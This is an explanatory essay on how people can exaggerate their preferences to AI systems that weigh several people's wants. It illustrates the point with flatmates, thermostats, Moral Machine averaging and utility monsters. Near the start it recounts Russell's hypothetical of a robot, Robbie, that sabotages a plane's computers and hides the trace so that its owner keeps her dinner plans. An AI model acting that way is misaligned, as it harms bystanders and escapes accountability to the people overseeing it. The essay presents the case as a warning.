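# Strategic exaggeration of preferences to impartial AI aggregators

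## What an AI that serves everyone equally needs to know

Strategic exaggeration of preferences means overstating or understating how much one wants something to change a decision that affects a group. Economists have long studied it in voting and in the funding of public goods. It also matters for AI, because one system can act for several people at once and has to learn from them what they want. If a family shares a household assistant, or a firm lets an AI agent draw up the holiday rota, anyone whose answers affect the result has some reason to misstate their preferences.

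An *impartial aggregator* is an AI that chooses what is best for a group, giving each member's wants equal weight. An *owner-loyal assistant* is an AI that acts on the wants of the one person it belongs to. An AI's *principals* are the people it acts for, so an impartial aggregator has several and an owner-loyal assistant has one. A *report* is anything the AI takes as evidence of what a principal wants, including statements, ratings, votes and observed behaviour.

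### Loyal machines and utilitarian machines

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), proposed building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. He was reacting to the usual practice in AI, where engineers write down an objective for the machine to pursue. People seldom manage to write down everything they care about, and a capable machine will pursue a wrong objective as efficiently as a right one. Russell's machine therefore starts out uncertain about what people prefer and learns mainly from what they do.

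There are many humans, and their preferences conflict. Russell first considers the simplest solution, a machine that ignores everyone except its owner. In his example, Harriet owns a robot called Robbie and has agreed to meet the secretary-general on the evening of her wedding anniversary. Robbie saves the anniversary dinner by arranging a computer fault that delays the secretary-general's plane. Russell argues that making Harriet legally liable for the damage would not help much, since Robbie would then make sure nobody could trace the fault. The law also permits a lot of objectionable conduct. Robbie could cut in line at the supermarket, or walk past a stranger having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream does not melt. Russell concludes that loyal AI is hard to make work unless the machine also considers people other than its owner.

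Rohin Shah, summarising the book for the Alignment Newsletter, notes that owner-loyal assistants would most benefit people who don't care about others, because an assistant whose owner does care has to rule out many more plans. Robin Hanson (2020), in the review *Russell's Human Compatible*, is less worried. He says Russell seems to picture a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot, whereas if nearly everyone has one, the other robots will watch for line-cutting and theft and coordinate to discourage them. This is a fair reply about broken rules, but it helps less when two owners want incompatible things and neither is breaking any rule.

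The other design Russell discusses is a utilitarian machine, which gives equal weight to everyone's preferences. Russell equates this with maximising the sum of everyone's utilities. Shah points to the "Somalia problem", which is that nobody would buy such a robot because it would go off to help the worst-off. Russell accepts that Robbie will need some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. Hanson answers that any extra weight on Harriet could bring back the motive to cut in line for her.

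A smaller group avoids most of these problems. If two flatmates buy an assistant together, neither expects it to leave to help people in Somalia, and the obvious instruction is to give the two of them equal weight. It is harder to say what the assistant must find out before it can follow that instruction.

### The assistance game, with one principal and with several

Russell and colleagues use a model called the *assistance game* to study how a machine learns what people want. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes its simplest form, which has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's job is to maximise the human's payoff function, the rule that scores each outcome, but only the human knows what that function is. The robot starts with a probability distribution over what the human's payoffs might be. It watches the human act, revises the distribution,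 then acts itself and keeps learning.

The human and the robot share a single score, so a human who misleads the robot sends it after the wrong outcome and bears the loss. The human does best by teaching the robot, and Shah points out that this can mean acting differently than the human would alone, because doing so tells the robot more.

The robot has good reason to defer to the human. Suppose it is considering an action worth *u* to the human, but doesn't know whether *u* is positive or negative. Acting yields *u* and switching itself off yields 0. If the robot waits and lets a rational human decide, the result is the larger of *u* and 0, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching itself off.

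This no longer holds with more than one principal. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that acts for *N* people, each with a private payoff function. The robot combines these functions into a single objective, for example by adding them up or by looking only at how the worst-off person fares. Because each person still pursues their own payoff, the game is no longer fully cooperative, and the paper examines whether people can get a better outcome by misrepresenting what they want. Even the off switch becomes less useful. If only one of several principals controls it, the decision to press it shows what the action is worth to that person, which may be quite different from its worth to the group.

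### Two flatmates and three plans

Anna and Carl share a flat and an assistant, which will arrange their living room according to one of three plans. Plan A makes it a music room, which Anna wants. Plan C makes it a study, which Carl wants. Plan B makes it an ordinary sitting room. Their true preferences are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Carl | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
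| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The entries are *utilities*, numbers that express how much a person wants an outcome. They carry more information than a ranking, and the standard way to define them is through gambles. Suppose Anna can choose between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. She is indifferent at *p* = 2/3, because two thirds of her utility for A (0.6) equals her utility for B (0.4). If she thought B barely better than C, a much smaller chance of A would be enough for her to choose the lottery.

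*Intensity* is how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, and it corresponds to the difference between the two outcomes' utilities. Anna prefers A to B by 0.2 and B to C by 0.4, so the second preference is twice as strong as the first.

The *sum rule* chooses the outcome with the highest total of reported utilities. If both flatmates report honestly, it picks B, which totals 0.8, while A and C total 0.6 each. B is neither flatmate's favourite, but it wins because Anna loses only 0.2 in moving from A to B while Carl gains 0.4, and Carl loses only 0.2 in moving from C to B while Anna gains 0.4.

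An assistant that asked only for favourites would get one vote for A and one for C, and would have no reason to consider B. Full rankings do not help much either. If a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none, all three plans tie with two points.

Any method that uses only rankings has this problem. Suppose Anna's utilities were (0.9, 0.1, 0) and Carl's were (0, 0.1, 0.9). Both would rank the plans as before, but the totals would now be 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, making the sitting room (B) the worst choice. A method that uses only rankings must choose the same plan in both cases, so it gets at least one wrong. The assistant has to know how far up each person's scale B lies. If each flatmate's worst plan is scored 0 and their best 1, B has the highest total whenever their two scores for it add up to more than 1. In the original example, each score is 2/3.

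So an impartial aggregator depends on intensities, which are much harder to check than favourites. Anyone who watched Anna for a week could probably guess that she wants the music room. But she knows far better than the assistant does how much she would mind the sitting room, and she may get her way by overstating it.

### What "equal weight" means without a common unit

Another difficulty would remain even if everyone were honest. The zero and the unit of a person's utilities are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Anna's numbers by ten, or adding five to each, would not change her choices between plans or between lotteries over plans. Adding a constant doesn't affect the sum rule's choice either, because it raises every plan's total by the same amount. Multiplying, however, can change which plan has the highest total. With Anna at (6, 4, 0) and Carl unchanged, the totals are 6, 4.4 and 0.6, and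 the assistant builds a music room.

In Russell's example, Alice may value a pinprick at −1 and a lollipop at +1, or she may value them at −1000 and +1000. In either case she will give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick, so her choices reveal the ratio between the two values but not their size. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another without anyone being able to discover it. Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, went further and held that comparing utilities between people is meaningless.

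A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi does not remove the need to choose a unit for each person's utility. Harsanyi assumed that an agent acting for a group satisfies the usual conditions of rational choice and is indifferent between two outcomes whenever everyone in the group is. It follows that the agent must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi argued separately that an impersonal agent should make the weights equal. But doubling Anna's weight has the same effect on the sum as halving the unit of her utility, which doubles her numbers, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until somebody has chosen the units.

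As Russell points out, the theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about the world. Where beliefs differ, each person's weight must change over time according to how accurate their predictions are. In Russell's example, one child is sure it will rain and wants to go to the cinema, while another is sure it will be sunny and wants to go to the beach. Both will happily agree to let the weather decide, and all the weight then goes to the child who predicted correctly.

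One way to fix the unit is *normalisation*, the convention of rescaling each person's reported utilities to a common standard before adding them. In one version of their game, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's utilities over the available options sum to 1, and Anna's and Carl's numbers follow that rule. Equal weight then means that each flatmate has one unit of utility to spread over the three plans. The convention doesn't establish whether Anna and Carl really care equally about the living room.

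Russell would rather treat the unit as something to find out. Russell suspects that comparisons between people are meaningful and that their scales differ, though typically not by very large factors. A machine could begin with broad assumptions about those scales and refine them by observation, perhaps with help from neuroscience. To see how much precision the machine would need, let one unit on Anna's scale be worth *k* units on Carl's. The totals for plans A, B and C are then 0.6*k*, 0.4*k* + 0.4 and 0.6, so B has the highest total when *k* is between 0.5 and 2. If the true rate is one to one, the assistant can misjudge the exchange rate between the flatmates by any factor smaller than two and still choose correctly.

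That is somewhat reassuring, but "not very large" could easily include a factor of three, which would change the choice to A. The extreme case is the philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster, a being that gains so much from every resource that the sum rule gives it nearly everything.

The disagreement between Arrow and Russell also affects what a person can usefully lie about. If the machine is built to measure how strongly people feel in absolute terms, Anna can claim to feel everything ten times as strongly as Carl does. If it normalises everyone's scores, that claim has no effect, and she can only misstate how her wants compare with one another. In the flatmates' case, she can still misstate her score for B, which is the only number that matters.

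### Where current assistants stand

Commercial assistants mostly serve the person using them, within limits that the developer sets. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is a fairly clear example. OpenAI revised it on October 29, 2026, and the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists faithfulness to human intent first among five values. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

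This is closer to an owner-loyal assistant than to an impartial aggregator, although one of the five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people whom the model's actions affect. OpenAI does not ask the model to total up everyone's utilities and act on the result. The company wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously.

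The October revision kept that position. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. It also quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, "or what future society should choose". OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

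Even so, some aggregation takes place before any user types a word, because developers train these models on feedback pooled from many people.

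## How overstating a want pays off

Whether Anna or Carl gains by misreporting depends on which reports the assistant accepts and how it combines them.

### No limit on the numbers

Suppose the assistant adds up the numbers it receives. If everyone reports honestly, it chooses plan B, the sitting room, which is worth 0.4 to each flatmate. If Anna multiplies her numbers by any factor above two, it chooses plan A and she gets 0.6.

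Carl can exaggerate too. If Anna's factor stays at 10, the sitting room wins when Carl's factor is between 5 and 20, and his study wins when it is above 20. At 21, for example, the totals are 6 for Anna's option, 12.4 for the sitting room and 12.6 for the study. To get her option back, Anna then needs a factor above 42, and Carl needs more than twice whatever she picks to get his study again.

This contest has no natural end because it has no *Nash equilibrium*, a set of reports in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Whatever the two factors are, at least one flatmate doesn't get their favourite plan and could get it by reporting a larger number. The winner is whoever reported last, so an assistant that adds up reports has to limit them.

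### One unit of utility each

One possible limit is to normalise the reports so that each person's numbers sum to 1. (Other ways of rescaling change the details.) Anna can still move points from B to A. If she reports (1, 0, 0) and Carl is honest, the totals are 1, 0.4 and 0.6. She gets her music room, gaining 0.2, and Carl loses 0.4.

Anna doesn't need to exaggerate that much. A report of (0.71, 0.29, 0) is enough, because it gives totals of 0.71, 0.69 and 0.6. Either way, much of the lie is an understatement. She has to rate the sitting room lower than she values it, because that compromise would otherwise win.

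Carl can do the same by reporting (0, 0, 1). If both exaggerate, A and C tie at 1 and the assistant tosses a coin. Each flatmate then has a 50% chance of a utility of 0.6, or 0.3 on average. In the table, Anna's utility comes first in each cell.

| | Carl is honest | Carl exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is honest | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.6 |
| Anna exaggerates | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Anna does better by exaggerating whether Carl is honest (0.6 against 0.4) or exaggerates (0.3 against 0). The same is true for Carl, so both exaggerate and each gets 0.3, less than the 0.4 they would each have got if both had been honest. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives the example of two colleagues, Doug and Ed, who compete for a prize by giving up time with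 their families. Both put in the extra effort, their efforts cancel out, and neither gets the prize.

The table covers only two reports per person, but exaggerating fully is Anna's best choice among all possible reports, whatever Carl does. When she reports (1, 0, 0), A totals at least 1 and no other plan can total more than 1, so A wins or ties. It ties only if Carl puts his whole unit on one other plan, and in that case no other report would serve Anna better.

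The assistant also doesn't get the information it asked for. The reports (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) show only each person's favorite plan, which a simple vote would have shown.

According to *Overstating*, strategic voters who can express intensities also overstate them in the equilibria of large elections with several candidates, and different voting rules then lead to the same results. *Preference intensity representation* shows that two rules that add up ballots are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extreme ballots, up to scale. Scoring each option from 0 to 100 and marking each option yes or no meet that condition, so a large strategic group would gain nothing from the finer scale. Neither result carries over to small electorates, where voters need not overstate. Anna and Carl still overstate, because with only two people a full exaggeration can never backfire.

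### Averaging a number

A group often has to choose a quantity, such as a budget or a temperature, and the obvious method is to average what people ask for. Suppose five people share a thermostat, and the assistant sets it to the mean of their reports. Four want 20 degrees and the fifth, Dora, wants 23. If everyone reports honestly, the assistant sets it to 20.6 degrees.

Dora can do better by exaggerating. The others' reports add up to 80, and all five must add up to 5 × 23 = 115 for the mean to be 23. She therefore reports 115 − 80 = 35 and gets exactly the temperature she wants.

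In general, let *N* people report, let *t* be one person's target and let *S* be the sum of everyone else's reports. The person needs a report *r* such that (*r* + *S*)/*N* = *t*, which gives

*r* = *Nt* − *S*.

If *m* is the average of the others' reports, the same formula becomes *r* = *m* + *N*(*t* − *m*). Dora's target is 3 degrees above the others' average, so she has to report 5 × 3 = 15 degrees above it. In a group of a hundred, she would have to ask for 320 degrees.

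Fickinger and colleagues derive the same expression for a robot that watches *N* people perform a task and imitates the average of what they do. The best false demonstration comes as close as possible to *N* times what the person wants, minus the sum of what the others have shown. A computer can find this demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of calculating it does little to prevent manipulation.

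### What happens when everyone adjusts

The other four may not accept 23 degrees. If one of them sees Dora's 35 and three reports of 20, the formula gives 5 as that person's best report, which brings the room back to 20. Dora then has to report 50 to get 23 again. Without limits on the reports, two people with different targets can never both be content, and their reports keep moving further apart.

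In *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyze the case where reports must stay within fixed bounds and each person's loss is the squared distance between the result and their target. An equilibrium always exists in this case. If all the targets differ, at most one person reports anything other than the upper or lower limit, and that person gets exactly the result they want.

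The proof uses a quantity that, for equal weights, is *x̄*² − (2/*N*)Σ*t*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *x̄* is the mean report and *x*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ are each person's report and target. When one person changes their report, this quantity changes by exactly as much as that person's loss. So anyone who lowers their own loss this way also lowers the quantity, and people who adjust one at a time move towards its minimum, which is an equilibrium. They need to see each other's latest reports but not each other's true targets.

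Suppose Dora's thermostat accepts reports from 10 to 30 degrees. She reports 30, and the other four choose reports that add up to 70, for instance 17.5 each. The mean is 20, which is what the four want, and Dora cannot go any higher. She is worse off than if everyone had reported honestly, which would have given 20.6. If three people wanted 23 and two wanted 20, the three would report 30, the two would report 10, and the room would be set to 22.

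*Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) gives a formula for this result. It rescales the range to run from 0 to 1 and shows that the equilibrium outcome is unique, though the reports that produce it are not always unique. With equal weights, the outcome is the median of the *N* true targets combined with the evenly spaced values 1/*N*, 2/*N*, up to (*N* − 1)/*N*. In one of the paper's examples, four people want 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The spaced values are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the median of all seven numbers is 0.5. In this example, the outcome equals the average of the true targets, although all four people vote 0 or 1.

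Exaggeration doesn't always distort the outcome of averaging, and averaging can serve a minority better than a majority vote would. Suppose the people who pay 30 percent of a tax want all of it to go to one kind of school, and the other taxpayers want all of it to go to another. A majority vote gives the first kind nothing, while averaging gives it 30 percent. Renault and Trannoy point out that some tax systems already work this way. French firms, for example, choose which institutions receive their training tax.

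Under their sufficient condition, a minority gains if its weight is larger than the majority's outcome on the 0-to-1 scale, with the scale oriented so that the minority wants a higher value. Dora's weight is 0.2 and the majority's 20 degrees is at 0.5, so she falls well short of the condition.

### The median

If the assistant instead uses the median of the five reports, it sets the room to 20 degrees. Dora's report of 35 has no effect, since the middle report is still 20. A person who wants a temperature below the median can't gain by lying either, because a lower report leaves the median where it is and a higher one can only move it further from their target. The median is *strategy-proof* here, meaning that nobody can gain by a false report, whatever the others report. This assumes that each person likes a temperature less the further it is from their target in either direction.

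The Victorian statistician Francis Galton preferred the median to the average for a related reason. According to *Statistical Investigations*, he complained that the average gives "cranks" voting power "in proportion to their crankiness".

But an honest Dora doesn't move the median either. It would stay at 20 even if she were freezing and the others barely noticed a degree either way. Measured by Li and colleagues' squared losses, total discomfort is 9 at the median and 7.2 at the honest mean of 20.6. If Dora alone lies, the mean rises to 23 and total discomfort to 36. If everyone is strategic and the range is 10 to 30, the mean returns to 20 and the total to 9, the same as the median. In this example, the mean is better than the median only if most people are honest, including Dora. Li and colleagues note that organisations still use the mean, for instance in paper reviews and student evaluations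 of teaching.

### Averaging moral preferences for self-driving cars

Researchers have proposed averaging for much larger questions than room temperature. The Moral Machine is an online platform that asks visitors which of two groups a self-driving car should harm when it must harm one. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 of these choices, made by 1,303,778 people, to estimate a *preference vector* for each person, a list of weights on features such as the number of lives lost. They then averaged the vectors. A car would multiply each option's features by the averaged weights, add up the results, and take the option with the higher total.

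Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study how this method treats a minority. In their model the population has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same true vector. The minority is a share α of the population, less than half. Each group can report any vector of length 1, and only the direction of the average matters. If the options are random, the share of cases on which two vectors disagree is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Each group therefore wants the average to point as close as possible to its own true direction.

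Even when everyone reports honestly, the minority wins less than its proportional share of disputed cases. The extended version of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) gives the minority's share of these cases as the angle between the average vector and the majority's vector, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. For a minority of 30 percent whose vector is at right angles to the majority's, this is about 26 percent. The share falls as the groups disagree more, to about 13 percent when their vectors are 150 degrees apart.

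The minority does worse when both groups report strategically. A minority with share α can pull the average away from the majority's report by at most an angle whose sine is α/(1 − α), which is about 25 degrees for a minority of 30 percent. The majority can cancel this pull by reporting a vector 25 degrees to the other side of its true one. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always find a report that brings the average exactly to the majority's true direction. The minority therefore loses every disputed case in any equilibrium where each group settles on a single report.

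Such an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true vectors is smaller than 180 degrees minus the minority's maximum pull. The limit is about 155 degrees for a minority of 30 percent and about 125 degrees for one of 45 percent. Beyond the limit, whatever the groups report, at least one of them has a reason to change its report.

The minority does worse here than in the school-tax example because the majority can always cancel the minority's effect on the average. A taxpayer who already gives nothing to the other side's schools cannot give less, but someone reporting a preference vector can always rotate it further. A designer who wants to protect minorities should therefore consider which reports to permit as well as how to average them.

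The model is deliberately simple. Real groups are not uniform, and visitors to the Moral Machine choose between pairs of outcomes rather than stating a vector, which makes it harder to calculate a precise lie. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group need not collude, as long as each knows the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. The weakness under honest reporting is more worrying in practice because it doesn't require anyone to act strategically.

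The paper also considers two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to lie in its model, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and using that person's vector is strategy-proof and gives the minority its way with probability α. The obvious objection is that it leaves momentous decisions to chance. For Anna and Carl it would mean a coin toss between the music room and the study, worth 0.3 to each of them, the same as when they both exaggerate.

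### When exaggeration pays

Anna doesn't need to know Carl's report to exaggerate well, but that is only because the group has two people. Suppose a third flatmate moves in with the same preferences as Carl, and both of them are honest. If Anna is honest too, B and C tie at 1.2, which is worth 0.2 to her on average. If she reports (1, 0, 0), C wins and she gets nothing. Her best report is now (0, 1, 0), which secures the sitting room (B) and gives her 0.4. To choose that report, she has to know that the music room (A) can't win.

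With the thermostat, a wrong guess about what others will report leads to overshooting. Suppose two of the five people want 23 degrees, and each assumes that the other four will be honest. Each reports 32, and the room ends up at 24.8 degrees, which is 1.8 degrees too warm for them. If both had been honest, it would have been 1.8 degrees too cold.

*It's Not All Black and White* (2025) measures how much a person must know about other people's reports to lie safely. It defines a safe lie as one that never leaves the liar worse off than honesty would, whatever the unknown reports are, and sometimes leaves the liar better off. One rule it examines divides goods among people according to their reported values, with each person's values adding up to the same total. When there are at least three goods, a liar under this rule needs to know at least one other person's report to lie safely, and one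 is enough.

People who are willing to take risks can act on what they expect others to want. Li and colleagues show that someone who knows only the probabilities of others' targets still exaggerates by a factor of one divided by their own weight, up to the limit of what they can report. If five people have equal weights and every target between 0 and 1 is equally likely, anyone with a target below 0.4 reports 0 and anyone with a target above 0.6 reports 1, so on average four of the five report an extreme.

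In a larger group, each person's report has less weight in the mean, so a person has to exaggerate more to shift it by the same amount and can't shift it as far. If reports are capped at 30 degrees, Dora can raise the mean by at most 1.4 degrees in a group of five and by 0.07 in a group of a hundred. Even a slight reluctance to lie, or a little effort, might outweigh a gain that small.

A large group weakens each person's motive to exaggerate, but if people exaggerate anyway, the group's average can still be inaccurate. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, calculate that when the average taste of a very large group is in the middle of a 0-to-1 scale, the average of their strategic reports can still be off by roughly 0.2 in either direction.

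**Conflict of interest.** If all five people wanted 23 degrees, none of them would have any reason to lie. But a person has some motive to lie whenever the outcome is not their favourite and they can still change it. Even a very small conflict can cause a large loss if people pursue every advantage. Suppose Anna's utilities were (0.51, 0.49, 0) and Carl's were (0, 0.49, 0.51). Anna would gain only 0.02 by exaggerating if Carl were honest, but if both exaggerated, each would get 0.255 instead of 0.49.

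**Concern for others.** Suppose Anna adds Carl's utility to her own with a weight of λ. In the original example, the music room is still worth 0.6 to her, since Carl gets nothing from it, but the sitting room is now worth 0.4 + 0.4λ. If λ is above one half, she prefers the sitting room and has no reason to understate its value. She needs much less concern for Carl when the compromise is nearly as good as her favourite. In the near-tie with utilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a weight of about 0.04 is enough.

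Guilt works differently. Fickinger and colleagues mention it, along with altruism and reciprocity, among the deterrents to lying that economists have studied. Suppose guilt lowered Anna's payoff by 0.25 whenever she lied. If she expected Carl to be honest, she would be honest too, since exaggerating would gain her only 0.2. If she expected him to exaggerate, she would also exaggerate, since honesty would leave her with nothing and lying would leave her with 0.3.

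## Utility monsters and attempts to put everyone on one scale

The sum rule favours whoever reports the largest numbers. Anna's have so far been lies, but in 1974 Robert Nozick asked what would happen under such a rule if someone's large numbers were true.

### Nozick's monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total utility. He imagined utility monsters, who gain enormously more from any sacrifice by others than the others lose. Maximising total utility would then require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw", which Nozick thought plainly unacceptable.

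Suppose Anna and Carl have 100 euros to divide, and each must get at least one. Carl's utility is the natural logarithm of the amount he gets, so each extra euro is worth less to him than the one before. Anna's utility is nine times the logarithm of the amount she gets. If each has *x* euros, one more is worth about 9/*x* to Anna and 1/*x* to Carl. Their total utility is highest when one more euro would be worth the same to both, which happens when Anna has 90 euros and Carl has 10. If Anna's factor were 99 instead of nine, Carl would get one euro.

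Derek Parfit replied in 1984 that Nozick's monster is a "deep impossibility". Billions of people would be starving, though a small part of the monster's resources could relieve them. This could maximize total utility only if the monster's life were millions of times better than any life we know of, and Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine such a life.

In *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, Ponthiere (2024) answers that a monster needn't be especially well off. All that matters is how much its well-being responds to extra resources. If we subtract a million from Anna's utility at every level, she becomes miserable, but the sum rule still gives her 90 euros and Carl 10. Ponthiere also defines a kind of monster that needn't take everything. A person is an *S*-utility monster if the sum rule leaves everyone else at most a fraction *S* of an equal share. Carl gets 10 euros where an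 equal share is 50, so Anna is a monster at *S* = 0.2. Ponthiere says that how small *S* has to be before we should object is an ethical question.

In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell (2021) accepts that happiness may have an upper limit but points out that suffering has no obvious one. Chappell imagines a monster who can't die and is in constant agony. A resource that would spare an ordinary person a week of mild suffering would spare this monster a year of torture. If nobody owns the resources yet, giving them all to the monster seems right. Chappell concludes that there is nothing absurd about one individual's interests outweighing everyone else's, and that much of the force of Nozick's example comes from the familiar idea that benefits matter more to people who are badly off.

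Some people would still prefer to spread the benefits. Suppose the monster's well-being is −220 and nine other people are at −200. There are ten units of a resource, each worth two points to the monster or one point to anyone else. Giving the monster all ten puts everyone at −200, while sharing them equally leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199. Chappell finds equal sharing unfair here, but accepts that others may disagree.

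Chappell's monster shows why an impartial aggregator should not simply ignore large numbers. Ignoring them would protect it from some liars, but it would also lead it to ignore a person in agony.

### True, false and cultivated claims

Anna's factor of nine could be true or false, or she could have made it true on purpose.

If the claim is true, the assistant has the right information and the sum rule is working as intended. Anyone who dislikes the 90–10 division then has an ethical objection to the rule, which better lie detection would not resolve.

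If Anna's claim is false, the case presents a problem of incentives rather than an ethical puzzle, because the assistant relied on a number that Anna could gain by inflating. Suppose her real utility function is the same as Carl's. An equal division then gives a total utility of 7.8 and the 90–10 division gives 6.8, so a utilitarian has as much reason as Nozick to object to the 90–10 division.

Anna might also have made herself want money more because the assistant rewards strong wants. Her report would then be accurate, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't flag it. The rule gave her an incentive to change, which is one problem. Somebody also has to decide the ethical question of whether a want she acquired in order to get more deserves the same weight as Carl's.

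### Three ways to rescale a report

The usual defence against inflated claims is to normalise each person's reports, so that multiplying them all by nine has no effect. In the formulas below, *u*ᵢ is a person's reported utility for option *i*, *ū* is the average of that person's reports over all the options, and σ is the standard deviation of those reports, which is the square root of their average squared distance from *ū*.

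| Scaling | Rescaled score for option *i* | What is equal for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Range | (*u*ᵢ − min)/(max − min) | The gap between worst and best |
| Mean to maximum | (*u*ᵢ − *ū*)/(max − *ū*) | The gap between a random choice and the best |
| Variance | (*u*ᵢ − *ū*)/σ | The spread of the scores |

Each scaling gives "equal weight" a different meaning. Stuart Armstrong, in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, describes range scaling as based on the difference between perfect utopia and perfect dystopia, and wonders why the dystopia should matter. Armstrong finds mean-to-maximum scaling more appealing, because an agent's purpose is, in a sense, to move the world from a random outcome to the best one.

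Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) make the case for variance scaling in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Most of their examples concern one person undecided between several moral theories, but the mathematics is the same for several people. They ask which scaling gives everyone "equal say" and offer two ways to define this precisely.

One argument for variance scaling is geometric. A report on three plans is a point in three-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each plan. The reports of people who don't care which plan wins lie on the line where all three coordinates are equal. These people have no influence on the choice, so a report's distance from the line is a natural measure of its influence. This distance is proportional to σ, so variance scaling puts every report at the same distance from the line. If distance is instead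 measured by the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument leads to range scaling.

The other argument is that under equal say, slightly more weight should improve the expected decision by the same amount for whoever receives it. This assumes that nobody knows beforehand how the weight will be divided among people with different wants. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that only variance scaling meets this requirement if the assistant uses the same scale to choose and to measure the improvement.

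They also argue that range scaling gives too much say to anyone who divides outcomes into two groups. In their example, Sophie gives 99 percent credence to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives 1 percent to the view that lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Lying is at the very bottom of the absolutist scale, while a few lives are only a tiny part of the utilitarian scale. After range scaling, the absolutist view therefore wins, and it would still win if Sophie's credence in it were only 0.000001 percent.

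A similar imbalance could arise between flatmates. If Carl finds every household arrangement either fine or intolerable, he uses the whole scale in ordinary decisions, while Anna, who keeps the ends of her scale for disasters and miracles, uses hardly any of it.

That comparison assumes that the assistant rescales once, over all the decisions the flatmates might face. It could instead rescale for each decision separately, but then Carl's faint preference about the colour of a bin would count as much as Anna's strong preference about where she sleeps. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that rescaling separately can also produce cycles, in which the assistant prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. They recommend rescaling over all decisions, though they admit that this is much harder. It would also let Anna exaggerate how much this decision matters to her compared with others.

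All of these scalings treat a true factor of nine the same as a false one. After rescaling, Anna's utilities for money are the same as Carl's, so the assistant gives each of them 50 euros. This is the right result if she was lying. It may also be right if fairness requires giving less weight to the claims of a real utility monster, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention as one possible purpose of rescaling. But the same rescaling would make the agony of Chappell's monster count no more than somebody else's mild discomfort.

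### Anna's lie on the new scales

Anna got her music room by reporting (1, 0, 0) when each person's numbers had to sum to 1. If everyone's worst option scores 0, the sum-to-1 rule is also a way of scaling preferences, because it makes the distance from minimum to mean the same for everyone. Amartya Sen mentioned this scaling in 1970 as an alternative to range scaling that looked equally fair.

The table shows what the same lie does on each scale if Carl is honest. Carl's utilities are the reverse of Anna's, so his preference for the study (C) over the music room (A) is as large as her honest preference for A over C. For A to beat C on a given scale, Anna's lie has to widen the gap between her reported utilities for the two.

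| Scaling | Anna's gap between A and C, honest | Gap after reporting (1, 0, 0) | Choice after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum to 1 | 0.6 | 1 | A |
| Range | 1 | 1 | Tie between A and C |
| Mean to maximum | 2.25 | 1.5 | C |
| Variance | 2.41 | 2.12 | C |

When the numbers must sum to 1, the points that Anna takes from the sitting room (B) go to the music room (A), which widens the gap between A and C. Under range scaling, A already has the highest possible score and C the lowest, so taking points from B only stops the compromise from winning. The totals for A, B and C are then 1, 0.67 and 1. A coin toss between A and C is worth 0.3 to her, less than the 0.4 she would have got by reporting honestly.

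Under variance scaling, the lie backfires. Anna's honest score for B is fairly near the middle, so it adds little to the spread of her scores. Moving B to the bottom adds much more. Because the assistant keeps the total spread constant, it has to shrink the gap between A and C. The totals become 0.08, −0.44 and 0.36, so Anna gets Carl's study, her worst outcome.

If Carl reports honestly, Anna cannot get more than 0.4 by misreporting on any of the three new scales. But this depends on the flatmates' particular utilities.

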